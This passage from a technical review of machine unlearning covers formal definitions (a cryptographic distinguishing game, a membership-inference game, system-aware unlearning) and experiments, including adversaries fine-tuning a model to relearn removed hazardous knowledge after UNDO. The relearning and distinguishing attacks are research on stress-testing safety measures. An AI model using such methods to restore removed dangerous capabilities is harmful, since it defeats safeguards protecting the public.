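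The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge, which the researchers tested on an existing model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training. Their main experiments also limit the adversary to 500 training steps on a small model, so they don't establish what an adversary with far more compute could recover.

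Lee and colleagues aim to remove a capability from a model. Their forget set consists of examples that demonstrate the capability, which need not come from the training data. The effort needed to recover the capability therefore measures how well the model has forgotten a concept, although the choice of examples still determines which concept an evaluator tests.

### A game between a challenger and an adversary

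An observer with unlimited patience might not want to recover anything, only to find out whether a company really retrained. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, define unlearning by a game like those that cryptographers use to define secure encryption:

1. The challenger reveals the training and unlearning algorithms.
2. The adversary chooses a training set D.
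3. The challenger trains a model on D and gives it to the adversary.
4. The adversary chooses a forget set F from D.
5. The challenger makes one model by unlearning F and another by retraining on D∖F.
6. The challenger presents the two models in random order. In the white-box version the adversary sees their weights, and in the black-box version the adversary can only query them.
7. The adversary guesses which model is which.

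An algorithm achieves computational unlearning if every efficient adversary guesses correctly with probability below ½ plus a negligible amount. "Efficient" means the adversary's running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter λ. "Negligible" means the amount shrinks faster than every power of 1/λ, as 2^(−λ) does.

Unlike (ε, δ)-unlearning, this definition ignores adversaries who would need an impractical amount of computation, but it allows a far smaller difference between the models. It also gives the adversary the original model, which helps the adversary a great deal.

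Retraining trivially passes the game, so a useful definition also has to limit how much computation unlearning takes. The paper's condition for this has the inequality backwards, since it requires unlearning to take more computation than retraining. A nearest-neighbour classifier passes the game with little computation because it stores its training examples and labels a new input by looking up the most similar ones. Deleting an example from storage therefore gives exactly the model that retraining would.

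### What the game rules out

Brimhall and colleagues prove that no deterministic unlearning algorithm can pass if training is random. The adversary has the original model and the algorithm, so they can run the algorithm themselves and see which of the two models, unlearned or retrained, matches the result. This attack can fail only if retraining produces the same model. If retraining produces no single model more than 1% of the time, the adversary wins at least 99.5% of games. The theorem rules out Selective Synaptic Dampening and some certified methods, which add randomness during training but not unlearning.

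If training is deterministic, the adversary can instead retrain without F and look for a match. The unlearning algorithm then has to reproduce the retrained model exactly.

These results are correct, but they show that the game requires more than forgetting. Suppose an operator retrains without F but always uses the same random seed. The new model contains no trace of F, but the adversary can repeat the run and recognise the result, so the operator loses. An operator can therefore lose because the model reveals how it was trained, even if it retains nothing about the deleted data.

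The third result covers operators who apply differential privacy to a model's answers, leaving the model unchanged and adding fresh noise to every answer. Brimhall and colleagues show that this method passes the black-box game only if δ is negligible and ε is at most ln(1 + a negligible amount). Such a model is useless, because the adversary may ask to delete the entire training set, and the retrained model has then learned from nothing. Since the operator's model never changes, the original must also be indistinguishable from an untrained one.

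Brimhall and colleagues stress that the result need not apply when the noise enters during training. It also depends on letting the adversary ask more questions as λ grows, whereas private query systems usually set a fixed limit. Brimhall and colleagues think a fixed limit would be impractical for unlearning, because the operator would eventually have to retrain.

They also played the game against four existing methods, using small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. One of their adversaries measured how far each candidate's answers were from the original model's. Unlearned models tended to stay closer to the original than retrained ones. The adversaries guessed correctly more than 60% of the time with random forget sets of every size tested, and every time when the forget set was a whole class. Against a certified method with a forget set of 1,000 images, the adversary won every time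 at all the noise levels tested. A certificate only limits how far the unlearned model can be from the retrained one, and the adversary could exploit the unlearned model being on the side nearer the original.

### Putting a concept into the game

Computational unlearning still takes a list of examples as its target. The target could be a concept if the second model in step 5 were trained on D∖C while the unlearning algorithm still received only F. The algorithm would also need a description of C, because the same F can fit several concepts. Brimhall and colleagues recognise this problem in practice, noting that making a language model forget weapons takes more than deleting every text containing the word "weapon", and that the model might infer the concept without any explicit examples.

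The game in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) is harder to adapt. The adversary gets only the unlearned model and some examples, and must decide whether the examples come from the forget set or from data the model never saw. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "never seen" in the two cases, averaged over all ways of dividing the data. Retraining gives every adversary an advantage of exactly zero, even with a fixed seed, because any bias towards particular examples cancels out when those examples swap between the two sets.

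Tu and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-unlearning limits the advantage to

2 · (1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)).

With δ = 0, this bound on the advantage is 0.10 for ε = 0.1 and 0.92 for ε = 1. Once ε reaches ln 3 (about 1.1), the bound no longer limits the advantage. In tests on CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues scored each method as 1 minus the best advantage their attacks achieved. Retraining scored 0.993 and Selective Synaptic Dampening 0.888, but a model with no unlearning still scored 0.587. They attribute this partly to weak attacks, so a high score may reflect the weakness of the attacks as much as how well the model has forgotten.

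A model can pass this test with its concept of a cat intact, because the test checks only whether the model retains information about particular photographs. A larger forget set wouldn't help as long as the unused examples still show cats.

### Counting only what the system still stores

The usual reference model is retrained on all the remaining data, including data the operator may have discarded long ago. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that this standard protects against an unrealistic observer. They instead consider an observer who breaks into the system after a deletion and sees everything in it and nothing else.

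Let I(D, F) be the state of the system after it has learned from D and processed the deletion of F. This includes the model, stored examples and any saved statistics. The system achieves system-aware (ε, δ)-unlearning if every D has a subset D′ such that, for every F and every set W of possible states,

Pr[I(D, F) ∈ W] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(D′∖F, ∅) ∈ W] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. So the system has to look as if it had only ever received D′∖F. The operator must fix D′ before any deletion requests arrive. Setting D′ = D and counting only the model as the state gives back ordinary (ε, δ)-unlearning.

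Suppose a company draws 100 records from 10,000, trains a model on them and discards the rest. If one of the 100 people asks for deletion, the company retrains on the other 99. Under the usual definition this is wrong, because retraining from scratch would draw a new sample of 100 from the remaining 9,999. Under the system-aware definition it is exactly right, and requests from the other 9,900 people require no work at all. (Strictly speaking, D′ must depend only on D, so one has to treat the sample as fixed once the company has drawn it.)

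Some learners select such a subset as part of training. A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and only the examples at the edge of the gap, the support vectors, affect the result. To delete a support vector under the usual definition, the operator must refit the machine to all the remaining data, where other examples may become support vectors. The system-aware definition lets the operator refit it to only the remaining support vectors.

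The storage saving can be large in theory. Earlier work proved that, under the usual definition, exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires storing the entire dataset. Lu and colleagues avoid this with a learner that goes through the examples in order and keeps one only if those already kept provide too little information about its direction in the data. The decision ignores labels, and deleting one kept example never makes another redundant. From n examples with d features, the learner keeps on the order of d·n^κ·ln n, where κ is a setting between 0 and 1. With a million examples, 10 features and κ = ½, that is about 138,000 examples, ignoring constants.

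The accuracy guarantee covers far fewer deletions, on the order of n^κ/(d ln n) from the kept examples. That is about seven here, and further factors reduce it. Deletions from the discarded examples don't count toward this limit. A higher κ allows more deletions but requires more storage.

### What the stored data can reveal

Lu and colleagues argue that it is safe to ignore the discarded data because D′∖F is a subset of D∖F and so never carries more information about the deleted examples. Their proof does not account for how D′ is chosen, which can depend on the examples that someone later deletes.

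For example, suppose a system stores only the largest number it receives. The data are 3, 5 and one person's number, which is equally likely to be 1 or 9. After that person asks for deletion, the system still holds 5 if the number was 1 and holds nothing if it was 9. An observer who knows how the data arose can therefore infer the deleted number from the system's memory, although the system satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0. The full remaining data, 3 and 5, would have revealed nothing about the deleted number.

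The definition is still reasonable when the choice of D′ reveals little, as with a random sample. But an operator has to check separately that the choice reveals little, because the definition doesn't guarantee it.

System-aware unlearning also takes a list of examples as its target. Replacing F with the full concept set C would turn it into a concept-level definition, and the operator would then need to look for the concept only among the examples the system had kept. This could be an advantage for a small linear classifier. For a large language model, no small subset of the training data is known to produce nearly the same model, so the operator would still have to search the whole corpus. The definition's observer also poorly represents someone who wants to restore a dangerous ability, because that person can bring data from outside the system.
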